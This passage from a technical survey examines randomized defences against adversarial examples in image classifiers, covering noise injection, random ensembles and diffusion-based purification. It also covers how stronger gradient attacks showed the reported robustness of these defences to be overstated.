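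Mixup inference, which blends the input with random images before classifying it, is one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues got around. They use it to illustrate that when every part of a defence is differentiable, an attack should target the whole defence, including any input transformation. Each blend is $\lambda x + (1-\lambda)s$, where x is the input, s is the random image and λ is the input's share, so its derivative with respect to x is λ. The choice of s doesn't depend on x, so the gradient averaged over many draws of s converges to the correct one, unlike in random pruning. Blending shrinks the adversarial perturbation, but an attacker who includes the blending in the gradient calculation can search for a perturbation that still works after shrinking.

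### Many small steps average the noise

These attacks all used EOT on the assumption that a random defence requires it. In 2022, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, tested that assumption by running attacks without EOT. The first defence tested rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 50 gradient computations per image, PGD with EOT (ten steps of five random draws each) succeeded on 100% of the images. PGD without EOT (50 steps of one draw each) also succeeded on 100%.

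They then reran published attacks with one draw per step, changing only the number and size of the steps. The defences attacked include random resizing, random pruning, the ICLR paper's defences that rebuilt the image from random pieces, and two of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The table gives gradient computations per image, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Defence | With EOT | Without EOT |
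|---|---|---|
| Random rebuilding of the image | 30,000 (100%) | 1,000 (99.0%) |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 (100%) | 200 (100%) |
| Random pruning of activations | 5,000 (100%) | 500 (100%) |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 (100%) | 40,000 (98.4%) |
| "The Odds are Odd", a noise-based detector | 4,000 (100%) | 4,000 (96.1%) |

Gao and colleagues used the attackers' code, so the pruning result may come from the faulty version of that defence. K-winners-take-all keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, which involves no randomness. In that row, the attacker averages to smooth a jagged loss rather than to deal with random answers. The resizing result is the clearest, with 200 gradients working as well as 30,000.

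This happens because PGD adds up its steps. Over a hundred very small steps the image hardly changes, so the attack in effect samples a hundred gradients at nearly the same point, and their sum points in roughly the same direction as their average. Taking the sign at each step loses some of the benefit of averaging. For the earlier pixel, whose gradient has mean 1 and standard deviation 5, a hundred steps, each a hundredth of the size and based on a single draw, produce a net movement in the right direction about 95% of the time, nearly as often as one step with 100 draws. But on average the pixel travels only 16% of the full distance, because most of the small steps cancel out. The attacker can make up for this with larger steps or more of them, which is why tuning both matters so much.

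With enough noise, averaging several draws within each step works better than using the same computation to take more steps. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, aiming for particular wrong labels. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), plain PGD did well if it ran long enough. At 0.5, 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw. The barrage of 14 transforms is more random still, and averaging ten or twenty draws was not enough without a better loss and momentum.

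### EOT in standard test suites

In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched components of AutoAttack, the standard attack suite, on and off in tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For three adversarially trained networks, EOT typically changed the attack success rate by 0.1 percentage points or less, and sometimes lowered it. For a k-winners-take-all network, the change was up to about one point, also in both directions. These results alone do not show that EOT is nearly useless.

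None of these four networks makes a random choice at inference, so repeating the gradient computation gives the same gradient and averaging has no effect. In Melis and colleagues' version, turning EOT on also added only about one query per image, from 196 to 197 for the suite's opening attack on one of the networks. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes EOT in this attack as a single loop that runs before the main optimisation, rather than as averaging over fresh draws at every step.

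Gao and colleagues found EOT unnecessary where the noise was mild enough for PGD's own steps to average it out, and Melis and colleagues found it unnecessary where there was no noise. The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither justifies leaving EOT out of an attack on a very random defence.

Turning on EOT in a standard attack suite isn't enough either. On the tuned Imagenette defence, Sitawarin and colleagues found that AutoAttack with ten draws left 85.5% accuracy, and its "random" mode with twenty draws left 88.6%, practically the same as no attack. Their own attack left 6.3%. AutoAttack usually stops working on an image after one error. That is enough against a deterministic network, but a random network's error may be due to chance, so the attacker does better to keep raising the average loss. Even when they counted an image as broken after a single error at any point in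 the standard run, accuracy was 77.3%. Gao and colleagues recommend tuning ordinary attacks before adding more elaborate methods, which also shows how weak an attacker can be and still succeed.

### Learning to ignore the noise

Gao and colleagues give a reason to expect little robustness from random transforms. The transforms make a network less accurate, so defenders train it on transformed images until its accuracy recovers. This training makes the network more invariant to the transforms. A classifier F is invariant if $F(t_\omega(x)) = F(x)$ for every image x and every draw ω, where $t_\omega$ is the transform. A perfectly invariant classifier gives every image, including adversarial ones, the same answer it would give without the defence, so the training removes the defence's protection as it restores accuracy.

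They prove this for a simple problem in which each input x is a single number. Its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x comes from a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The best classifier takes the sign of x. The attacker may shift x by up to ε. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ² before classification, which spreads the inputs out and increases them by 1 on average.

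Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Without the defence this is $\Phi(1-\varepsilon)/\Phi(1)$, with Φ as in the formula for EOT's draws. Write $\Phi'(z) = \Phi(z/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$ for the blurred version. With the defence added and the classifier left alone, the share becomes

$$\frac{\Phi'(-\varepsilon)+\Phi'(2-\varepsilon)}{\Phi'(0)+\Phi'(2)}.$$

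Training on noisy data moves the boundary by 1 to cancel the shift, and the share falls to $\Phi'(1-\varepsilon)/\Phi'(1)$. A majority vote over many draws then cancels the blur too, which brings back the undefended classifier and its original robustness. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Classifier | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
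|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, boundary refitted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Refitted, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column shows the trade-off, with robustness falling as the classifier adapts to its noise. The column before it gives accuracy under attack as a share of all inputs, which the noise lowers from 69.1% to 60.9%. The noise looks protective in the last column only because that column leaves out inputs that were wrong before the attack, and the noise had already spoiled many of the answers an attacker could have changed. Attack success rates also leave out those inputs, so they can make a defence look more robust than it is.

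The example favours the argument because the undefended boundary is already in the best possible place, so noise can't improve it. Real networks have badly placed boundaries, and training on noisy images may move them. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested real networks on Imagenette. They used BaRT with up to six transforms, took a majority vote over 500 predictions, and attacked the networks before and after fine-tuning them on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a chosen label were almost impossible before fine-tuning and much more successful after it.

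Sitawarin and colleagues built Imagenette defences from one family of transforms at a time and attacked each for 200 steps. Their results show the same pattern.

| Transforms | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80.9% | 8.4% |
| Lossy compression | 83.6% | 3.6% |
| Geometric changes | 88.4% | 0.8% |
| Colour changes | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Blurring | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Edge detection | 97.6% | 0.0% |
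| Stylisation | 98.3% | 0.0% |

Networks that handled their transforms better got less protection from them. Sitawarin and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this order, because a longer attack would probably reduce the remaining figures to zero as well.

Gao and colleagues think such defences have some use against an attacker who knows little about the transforms and can make few queries, at least until that attacker works out the transforms and averages over them offline. They argue that stronger protection would require the network's answers to vary on adversarial images while staying stable on clean ones. They suggest dividing a task into independent parts, such as separate frequency bands in speech, each sufficient for a correct answer. Choosing among the parts at random would then force the attacker to fool all of them within a single budget.

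## Noise inside the network and random choice among networks

Some defences add noise to the network's weights or activations instead of randomly transforming the picture before it enters the network, so every run uses a slightly different network. Of the software defences, these are the most similar to an analog chip, where noise disturbs the stored weights and the currents that carry the activations. A defender can also keep several separate networks and pick one at random for each image.

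### Noise in the weights

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training decide how much noise each layer gets. Their method, PNI, replaces each weight v by

$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer and α is a number that the layer learns. With α = 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the spread of the weights. Every run draws new noise.

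Ordinary training drives α almost to zero, and PGD then reduces the network's accuracy to 0%. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined PNI with adversarial training and kept the noise on while generating the adversarial examples. Training then left noticeable noise in the early layers, with α reaching 0.77 in one of them, but almost none in the later layers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-20 trained this way kept 45.9% accuracy under seven steps of PGD, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training alone. Its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 83.8% to 84.9%.

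*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The distributions are normal, and training on adversarial examples sets the mean and standard deviation of each. A penalty during training keeps the distributions close to a common one chosen in advance. To classify an image, the defender draws 10 to 20 sets of weights and averages the output probabilities.

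Without adversarial training, the Bayesian network was no more robust than an ordinary one. With adversarial training, it reached 45.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.035 (about 9/255), compared with 31.1% for an adversarially trained network without noise. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the accuracies were 37.6% and 27.4%, respectively.

Both teams knew that random gradients can mislead an attacker, and both tried to rule this out by running their attacks for more steps. Liu and colleagues drew new weights at every PGD step and expected the noise to cancel out over many steps. Going from 20 steps to 1,000 barely changed the accuracy. Rakin and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off between 40 and 100 steps, and argued that a defence based on misleading gradients should eventually have broken. They also checked PNI for five signs of masked gradients listed by Athalye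 and colleagues, such as a single-step attack doing better than a multi-step one, and found none.

### Averaging within each step

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, attacked the published Adv-BNN networks again, this time averaging the gradient over several draws of the weights at each step. Problems in the published code limited the test to STL-10. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under 150 steps of PGD at two budgets.

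| Network | No attack | 0.035, one draw per step | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw per step | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 53.9% | 30.6% | n/a | 10.8% | n/a |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

In the original evaluation, Adv-BNN led by about ten points at the smaller budget. Averaging gradients removed 7.3 of those points. The rest disappeared because Zimmermann also tuned the noise-free network, which raised its accuracy from the 27.4% that Liu and colleagues reported to 30.6%. Training Adv-BNN on examples made with averaged gradients put it slightly ahead again, but Zimmermann thinks the choice of training settings could explain a lead that small.

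PNI did no better. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, trained PNI networks on 100 classes of ImageNet and attacked them with ten steps of PGD, restarting each attack five times. At a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 without noise kept 50.9% accuracy. With noise in the weights, it kept 60.6% when the attack used one draw per step, but only 44.5% when the attack averaged over 25 draws per step. In all sixteen combinations of network, budget and noise placement they tested, including some with a transformer, PNI looked better than no noise under plain PGD and worse under averaged PGD. They conclude that passing the five-point checklist does not rule out masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

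Gao and colleagues found that taking many small steps often has the same effect as averaging, but 1,000 steps with one draw each did not have that effect here, perhaps because of the step size. In the earlier example of a pixel whose gradient has mean 1 and standard deviation 5, a single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, the pixel moves back and forth among nine positions. Once it reaches the limit in the right direction, further correct steps have no effect, but a wrong step still moves it back. After many steps, its average displacement settles at 47% of the budget. Steps of 0.5/255 would raise this to 83%, and averaging ten draws per step at the original step size would raise it to 86%. A test that adds steps without shrinking them can therefore level off well short of the strongest attack.

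### Training with noise and running with noise

Noise during training changes a network's final weights, and those weights remain if the defender later switches the noise off. Noise at inference changes the network's answers and obstructs the attack. Rakin and colleagues measured these two effects separately by attacking their PNI networks with the noise on and off. The table shows some of their results for accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, all from networks with adversarial training.

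| Network | No noise at any time | Noise in training only | Noise in training and at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 31.6% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 39.6% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 41.6% | 46.3% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 43.8% | 49.1% |

With the noise off, the attacker has exact gradients. Under this attack, the weights learned with noise were less robust than those learned without it in six of the seven networks tested. In the seventh, ResNet-56, they were 1.5 points more robust. They were also more accurate on clean images in all seven networks, so better clean accuracy was the main benefit of noisy training that remained with the noise off.

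A likely explanation is that the noise weakened the adversarial training, as it did for the random transforms on Imagenette, because PNI made its training examples with one noisy gradient per step. Weaker examples would leave a network closer to an ordinary one, which is more accurate on clean images and easier to attack. Consistent with this explanation, Zimmermann's table shows that when Adv-BNN trained on examples from the averaged attack, its clean accuracy fell from 59.9% to 53.2%, while its accuracy under that attack rose at both budgets. The PNI networks of Popovic and colleagues were likewise more accurate than the noiseless ones on clean images and less accurate under averaged PGD.

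Adding noise only at inference is rarely an option. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02, added at test time alone, reduced a network's accuracy to chance. Training with noise restored its accuracy and allowed the noise to be raised to 0.07, which improved measured robustness but reduced clean accuracy somewhat. Analog chips are inherently noisy, so training with simulated noise may be necessary just to keep them accurate.

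Testing whether noise at inference protects a network therefore requires comparing the same trained weights with the noise on and off, and averaging the gradient when the noise is on. Rakin and colleagues made this comparison but did not average the gradient. Popovic and colleagues averaged it but compared PNI with a separately trained network, so neither experiment isolates the effect of noise at inference under a strong attack.

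### More draws for the attacker or the defender

Däubener and Fischer varied how many random draws the attacker and the defender averaged, using several kinds of random network on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Accuracy fell as the attacker averaged more draws, but the number of defender draws made little difference. With 100 draws for the attacker, a Bayesian network kept 35.8% accuracy when it answered from a single draw and 36.5% when it averaged 100. A CIFAR-10 network with dropout went from 42.6% to 42.8%. Another network with random weights showed the largest change, from 44.7% to 48.0%, but its clean accuracy rose by twice as much. The attacks were single-step, so the results are better evidence about the effect of the draws than about the networks' robustness.

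Däubener and Fischer explain the asymmetry for classifiers whose scores are linear in the input. Let g be the direction that most quickly reduces the true label's lead over a wrong label, averaged over the defender's draws, with a length equal to the rate of reduction. Let d be the direction of the attacker's perturbation, scaled to length 1. A perturbation of length ε reduces the lead by ε g·d. The two sides draw independently, so the average reduction is

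$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[g \cdot d] = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[g]\cdot\mathbb{E}[d].$$

The average of g doesn't depend on how many draws the defender uses, but the attacker's number of draws still matters because more draws bring d closer to the best direction.

This formula also shows that the mismatch between the attacker's draws and the defender's gives limited protection. Noise in the defender's draws widens the angle between the perturbation and the defender's gradient, but it also makes that gradient longer, and on average the two effects cancel. If the attacker averages enough draws, the defender's noise makes the result vary more from one answer to the next but does not reduce the perturbation's average effect.

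### Picking a network at random

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proposed boosted adversarial training (BAT), a defence that chooses at random between only two networks. BAT trains the first network adversarially, then trains the second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples generated against the first. For each image, the defender uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The researchers hoped that a perturbation that fooled one network would fail on the other.

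Because there are only two networks, the attacker can compute the average gradient exactly, and Pinot and colleagues used it in a 100-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the pair kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the pair kept 40%, compared with 26% for the single network.

On CIFAR-10, taking the random choice into account seems to have made the attack weaker. If the first network in the pair is as robust as the network trained alone, an attacker who ignores the second network leaves the first right on 42% of images. Even if the second were right on all of them, the pair's accuracy would be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%, which is lower than the 55% left by the attack on both networks. The same thing happened with random pruning, where the averaged gradient was wrong. The averaged gradient is exact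 here, so the problem must have a different cause.

### An average that misleads

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, attribute the averaged attack's weakness to the objective it maximises. For classifiers that are linear in the input, they prove that each step of the attack is the same as a step against a single auxiliary classifier, whose weights are a weighted average of the members' weights. The defender never uses this classifier, and an input that fools it may fool none of the members.

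A small example shows how this can happen. An image has two pixels, and the attacker may change each by at most 1 in either direction. Call the changes u and v. Two networks, each used half the time, have the scores

$$f_1 = 0.5 + 10u + v, \qquad f_2 = 0.5 - 10u + v,$$

and a network is right when its score is positive. The gradients are (10, 1) and (−10, 1). Their average is (0, 1), about a tenth as long as either, because the networks disagree about the first pixel and nearly cancel out. Yet one perturbation fools both: with u = 0 and v = −1, both scores are −0.5. The true robust accuracy on this image is 0%.

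PGD on the average loss will usually miss this perturbation. It normally starts from a random point, so u is slightly above or below zero. If u is above zero, $f_2$ is the lower score. The cross-entropy loss gives more weight to the network with the lower score, so the attack increases u to lower $f_2$ further and ends at u = 1 and v = −1. There $f_2$ is −10.5, but $f_1$ is 9.5, so the first network is still right. The average loss there is about 5.2, compared with about 1.0 at the perturbation that fools both networks. The attack has therefore maximised the average loss correctly, but it reports 50% accuracy when the true accuracy is 0%.

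Averaging the scores instead of the losses, which worked well against BaRT, does not solve the problem here. The average score is 0.5 + v, which does not depend on u, so the attack would not change u. Averaged scores are the right target if the defender also averages scores, but this defender picks one network and uses its label.

Starting the attack at the original image, where u is exactly zero, would work on this example but fail on another. If 5 replaces 0.5 in both scores, no perturbation now fools both networks, but u = 1 fools the second and u = −1 fools the first, so the true robust accuracy is 50%. From u = 0, the average gradient changes only v and both scores fall to 4, so the measured robust accuracy is 100%. Dbouk and Shanbhag use a similar case to illustrate their argument.

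Their own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works on one network at a time. The version for linear classifiers proceeds as follows.

1. Sort the networks by how often the defender uses them, with the most used first.
2. For the next network, find the direction that fools it with the smallest change.
3. Add enough of this direction to the current perturbation to fool that network, if the budget allows it, and rescale the result to fit the budget.
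4. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the average accuracy of the ensemble. Then go back to step 2 until every network has had its turn.

In the first example, ARC begins with (−1, −1), which fools the first network. The best direction against the second is (1, −1). Adding 0.91 of it gives (−0.09, −1.91), which ARC scales down to about (−0.05, −1), and this fools both networks. ARC checks the share of wrong answers at every step instead of relying on the average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers that all classify the original image correctly, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them if such a perturbation exists, and that the averaged attack has no such guarantee. ARC is greedy, so it may still miss the best perturbation.

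Dbouk and Shanbhag then attacked BAT pairs on CIFAR-10, using five network architectures. The pairs were more robust than a single adversarially trained network under the averaged attack, but less robust under ARC for all five architectures. They add that training methods which push the members' gradients apart can make the averaged attack fail more often, and so inflate measured robustness.

The published CIFAR-10 figures show how a pair can be less robust than its better member. This calculation assumes the attacker can fool the second network on any image, as is true of most networks without adversarial training. On the 42% of images where the first network resists the attack, the pair is right only when it picks the first, which is 80% of the time. On the other 58%, the pair is right 20% of the time if no single perturbation fools both networks, and never if one does. The pair's overall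 accuracy under attack is therefore between 34% and 45%. It falls below the first network's 42% if a single perturbation can fool both networks on more than about 28% of the images where the first is vulnerable.

### When a random mixture can win

These results do not rule out that mixing networks can help. Let $R_i$ be the share of images on which an attacker can fool network i, and let the defender use it with probability $\alpha_i$. Against the mixture, the attacker has to choose one perturbation δ before knowing which network will answer. The expected share of errors is

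$$R_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta} \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{network } i \text{ is wrong on } x+\delta\}\right] \le \sum_i \alpha_i R_i.$$

The two sides are equal when a single perturbation can fool every network that separate perturbations could. The mixture gains when fooling one network means failing to fool another. In the most favourable case for two networks, the attacker can fool either of them on every image but never both at once. Each network alone then has a robust accuracy of 0%, and an even mixture has 50%. The mixture does better than its best member only if this gain is larger than the loss from sometimes using worse members. BAT's second network was probably much worse than its first, so the mixture needed a large gain to beat the first network alone.

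Even if a random classifier beats every one of its members, it can't beat every classifier that doesn't use randomness when there are two labels and the attacker faces no penalty for attacking. Let g(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "cat" for the image x. On a picture of a cat, the best attack reduces g to some minimum m, so the classifier errs with probability 1 − m. We can make a fixed classifier by drawing a threshold t once, uniformly between 0 and 1, and answering "cat" whenever g(x) is above t. The best attack on it succeeds if t is at least m, which also has probability 1 − m. The same reasoning works for pictures of dogs. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed classifiers therefore have the same error rate under attack as the random one, so at least one of them does as well or better.

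For an even mixture of two networks, the fixed classifiers are one that outputs "cat" if both networks do and one that outputs "cat" if either does. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* similarly concludes that deterministic versions of classifiers that add noise to the input can perform as well as the originals. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) also compare random and deterministic classifiers in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*.

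Pinot and colleagues nevertheless prove that a random mixture can beat any deterministic classifier, also for two labels. The results differ because their attacker doesn't use randomness and incurs a penalty for attacking, either a fixed amount λ for every image changed or an amount that grows with the size of the change. They justify the penalty by limits on computing power and the risk of detection. The proof takes any classifier $h_1$, finds the best attack on it, and mixes $h_1$ with the classifier $h_2$ that does best against that attack. With a fixed penalty, the probability of using $h_1$ must be greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only $h_2$ then succeeds with a probability below λ, so the penalty exceeds the expected gain.

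The equality in the threshold argument no longer holds when the attacker incurs a penalty λ for each perturbation. Suppose that λ is 0.3 and that the best perturbation raises a random classifier's chance of error on an image from 0 to 0.5. The attacker gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Against a fixed classifier, the attacker knows in advance whether the perturbation will work and uses it only if it will. Half of the thresholds are vulnerable, and the attacker gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 on each of these, for an average of 0.35 over all thresholds. Randomness helps the defender here because the attacker also incurs the penalty for attempts that fail.

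The theorem therefore applies best where each attempt is risky or takes substantial resources. Pinot and colleagues report BAT's robust accuracy at a fixed budget, a measure that does not account for that risk or resource use. The theorem also assumes that both sides find their best responses exactly, and it does not give the size of the improvement. BAT only approximates the theorem's construction, so the theorem does not guarantee the robustness measured for BAT.

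Whatever its effect on robustness, a random mixture can save computation, because it runs one network per image, whereas the fixed classifier that matches it may have to run them all. Dbouk and Shanbhag mention this saving as one reason random ensembles suit devices with little computing power.

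## Cleaning the input with a random generative process

Purification disturbs the image, as random transforms do, but then repairs it before classification. The defender adds enough random noise to mask a small perturbation, and a generative model that has learned what realistic images look like removes the noise. Ideally this removes the perturbation too. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defence isn't tied to one kind of attack, as adversarial training usually is.

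### DiffPure

The best-known version uses a diffusion model, which is trained to estimate the Gaussian noise added to images in varying amounts. The model can then generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start this process partway, from a noisy copy of the input. Their defence, DiffPure, has three steps.

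1. Take the input $x_a$, which may be adversarial, and add noise up to a chosen level t*, between 0 and 1:
$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$
Here α depends on t* and falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
2. Run the diffusion model from t* back to 0 in many small steps. Each step removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise.
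3. Give the result to the classifier.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models normally scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, which turns a budget of 8/255 into 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker may make.

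Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, and they prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. Neither result shows that purification defeats an attack, so the case for DiffPure depends on experiments. The distributions may still differ at the chosen t*. The bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, and it is smallest when t* is zero, which means no purification.

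Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure by attacking 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with AutoAttack, averaging over 20 random draws per step. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, against 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same type that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure kept 40.93%, against 37.89% for the best adversarially trained one. Randomness also seemed to matter a great deal, since accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 39.86% when they replaced the reverse process with a version that adds no fresh noise. They suggested that the more predictable version was easier to attack, but that need not mean it was less robust.

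### Getting a gradient through a long chain

DiffPure's noise is Gaussian and does not depend on the image, so EOT averages the right quantity here, which it did not for random pruning. But even one gradient is hard to compute. A backward pass needs the intermediate values of every layer, and purification runs a large network dozens or hundreds of times in a row. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory. The noise adds to the difficulty, since 100 denoising steps on one small CIFAR-10 image use more than 300,000 random numbers. Gradients can also vanish or explode over such a long chain (*DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li, 2023).

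Attackers have used several ways around the memory limit:

- BPDA with the identity function skips the purification on the backward pass. It needs almost no extra memory but ignores everything that purification does to the image.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, gets the gradient by solving a second equation that runs back from the purified image. It reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them, so numerical errors in the reconstruction end up in the gradient.
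- Lee and Kim's surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker can differentiate this shorter chain directly and use its gradient against the full defence.
- Gradient checkpointing stores only the image and the noise at each step, and recomputes the rest one step at a time during the backward pass. The gradient is exact, and the graphics card's memory use stays constant, but the attack takes about twice as long.

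Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, built their attack on checkpointing. The table compares attacks on DiffPure with the same type of classifier, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All used 20 draws per step. Lee and Kim ran 200 steps of PGD on 512 images, and Du and colleagues ran 100 steps on 510 images.

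| Tested by | Gradient | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | PGD | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD | 74.38% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD | 41.76% |

Every row uses the same number of draws, so averaging over more draws doesn't explain the drop of almost 40 points. Under PGD, changing only the gradient from adjoint to surrogate lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. With the surrogate gradient, changing the attack from AutoAttack to PGD lowered it by nearly 17. The last step down is harder to interpret because Du and colleagues used different images and a different rule for counting successes.

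Others obtained similar results with exact gradients. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports 45.83% for DiffPure under PGD with checkpointing and many draws. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29% and Lee and Kim 51.13%, both for a larger classifier. Du and colleagues also list *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) among the works that strengthened attacks on diffusion purification with better gradients and less memory.

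On ImageNet, Lee and Kim's attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 38.71%, only slightly below the 40.93% originally claimed, but they ran just 20 steps of PGD. Du and colleagues ran 50 steps with exact gradients and reduced it to 22%. They used only 100 images, so the margin of error is about eight points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap from the original claim.

These attacks are slow. Du and colleagues needed about 18 minutes per image for theirs, and nine days for a full experiment on DiffPure. The surrogate attack took about four minutes per image. The adjoint attack, which the original evaluation used, took 23 minutes and achieved almost nothing in their tests, so the original evaluation can't be defended as a faster approximation.

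### What purification adds

A normally trained classifier keeps practically no accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so some of the 42% to 47% that DiffPure keeps may reflect real robustness. Adversarial training gives more robustness. Lee and Kim's improved defence, which purifies each image eight times in succession and averages ten such runs, kept 55.82% accuracy under their attack. An adversarially trained network of the same type kept 66.01%.

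Lee and Kim found that DiffPure makes adversarially trained networks less robust, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported that it makes them more robust. In Lee and Kim's tests, one such network had 69.03% accuracy under attack on its own, 58.24% with moderate purification and 52.97% with heavier purification. One possible reason is that purified images differ slightly from the images the network was trained to defend.

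The 31-point benefit that Nie and colleagues measured from fresh noise in the reverse process also shrank. Lee and Kim compared the standard random sampler with DDIM, a faster sampler that in its usual form adds no noise during the reverse process. Both still start from a random noisy copy of the input. With 100 steps' worth of noise added to the input, accuracy under the stronger of two attacks was 44.77% for the random sampler and 37.15% for DDIM. With 200 steps' worth, it was 50.43% and 51.29%. The implementations differ, but the most likely explanation is that the fresh noise did more to obstruct the adjoint attack than to protect the classifier.

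Weak gradients can also hide a design mistake. GDMP, another diffusion defence, guides the denoising so that the output stays similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with guidance based on two measures of similarity.

| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD, surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel differences | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
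| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The guidance in the last version removes most of the protection, presumably because an output that stays close to the input also keeps the perturbation. Anyone testing with BPDA would still choose this version, because it is the most accurate on clean images and appears about as robust as the others.

### Purifying with an energy-based model

Before DiffPure, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, purified images with an energy-based model. This is a network that gives each image a single number U, its energy, which is low for realistic images. The defence repeats the Langevin update

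$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau Z_k, \qquad Z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

which moves the image towards lower energy and adds noise. Over a long run the image gradually loses any trace of where it started, and the perturbation disappears sooner than the object in the picture does. Runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness. Hill and colleagues settled on 1,500 steps, after which a normally trained classifier kept 54.90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under BPDA with EOT. They compared this with 45.8% for the original adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

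An exact gradient doesn't improve the attack on this model, for a reason that can be read off the update. The derivative of one step with respect to the image is

$$I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(X_k).$$

The model's activation function consists of two straight lines, so the energy U is piecewise linear and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The derivative of each step is then the identity, as is the derivative of all 1,500 steps together. BPDA with the identity function therefore gives the exact gradient, but this gradient contains no information about how the energy shapes the image's path.

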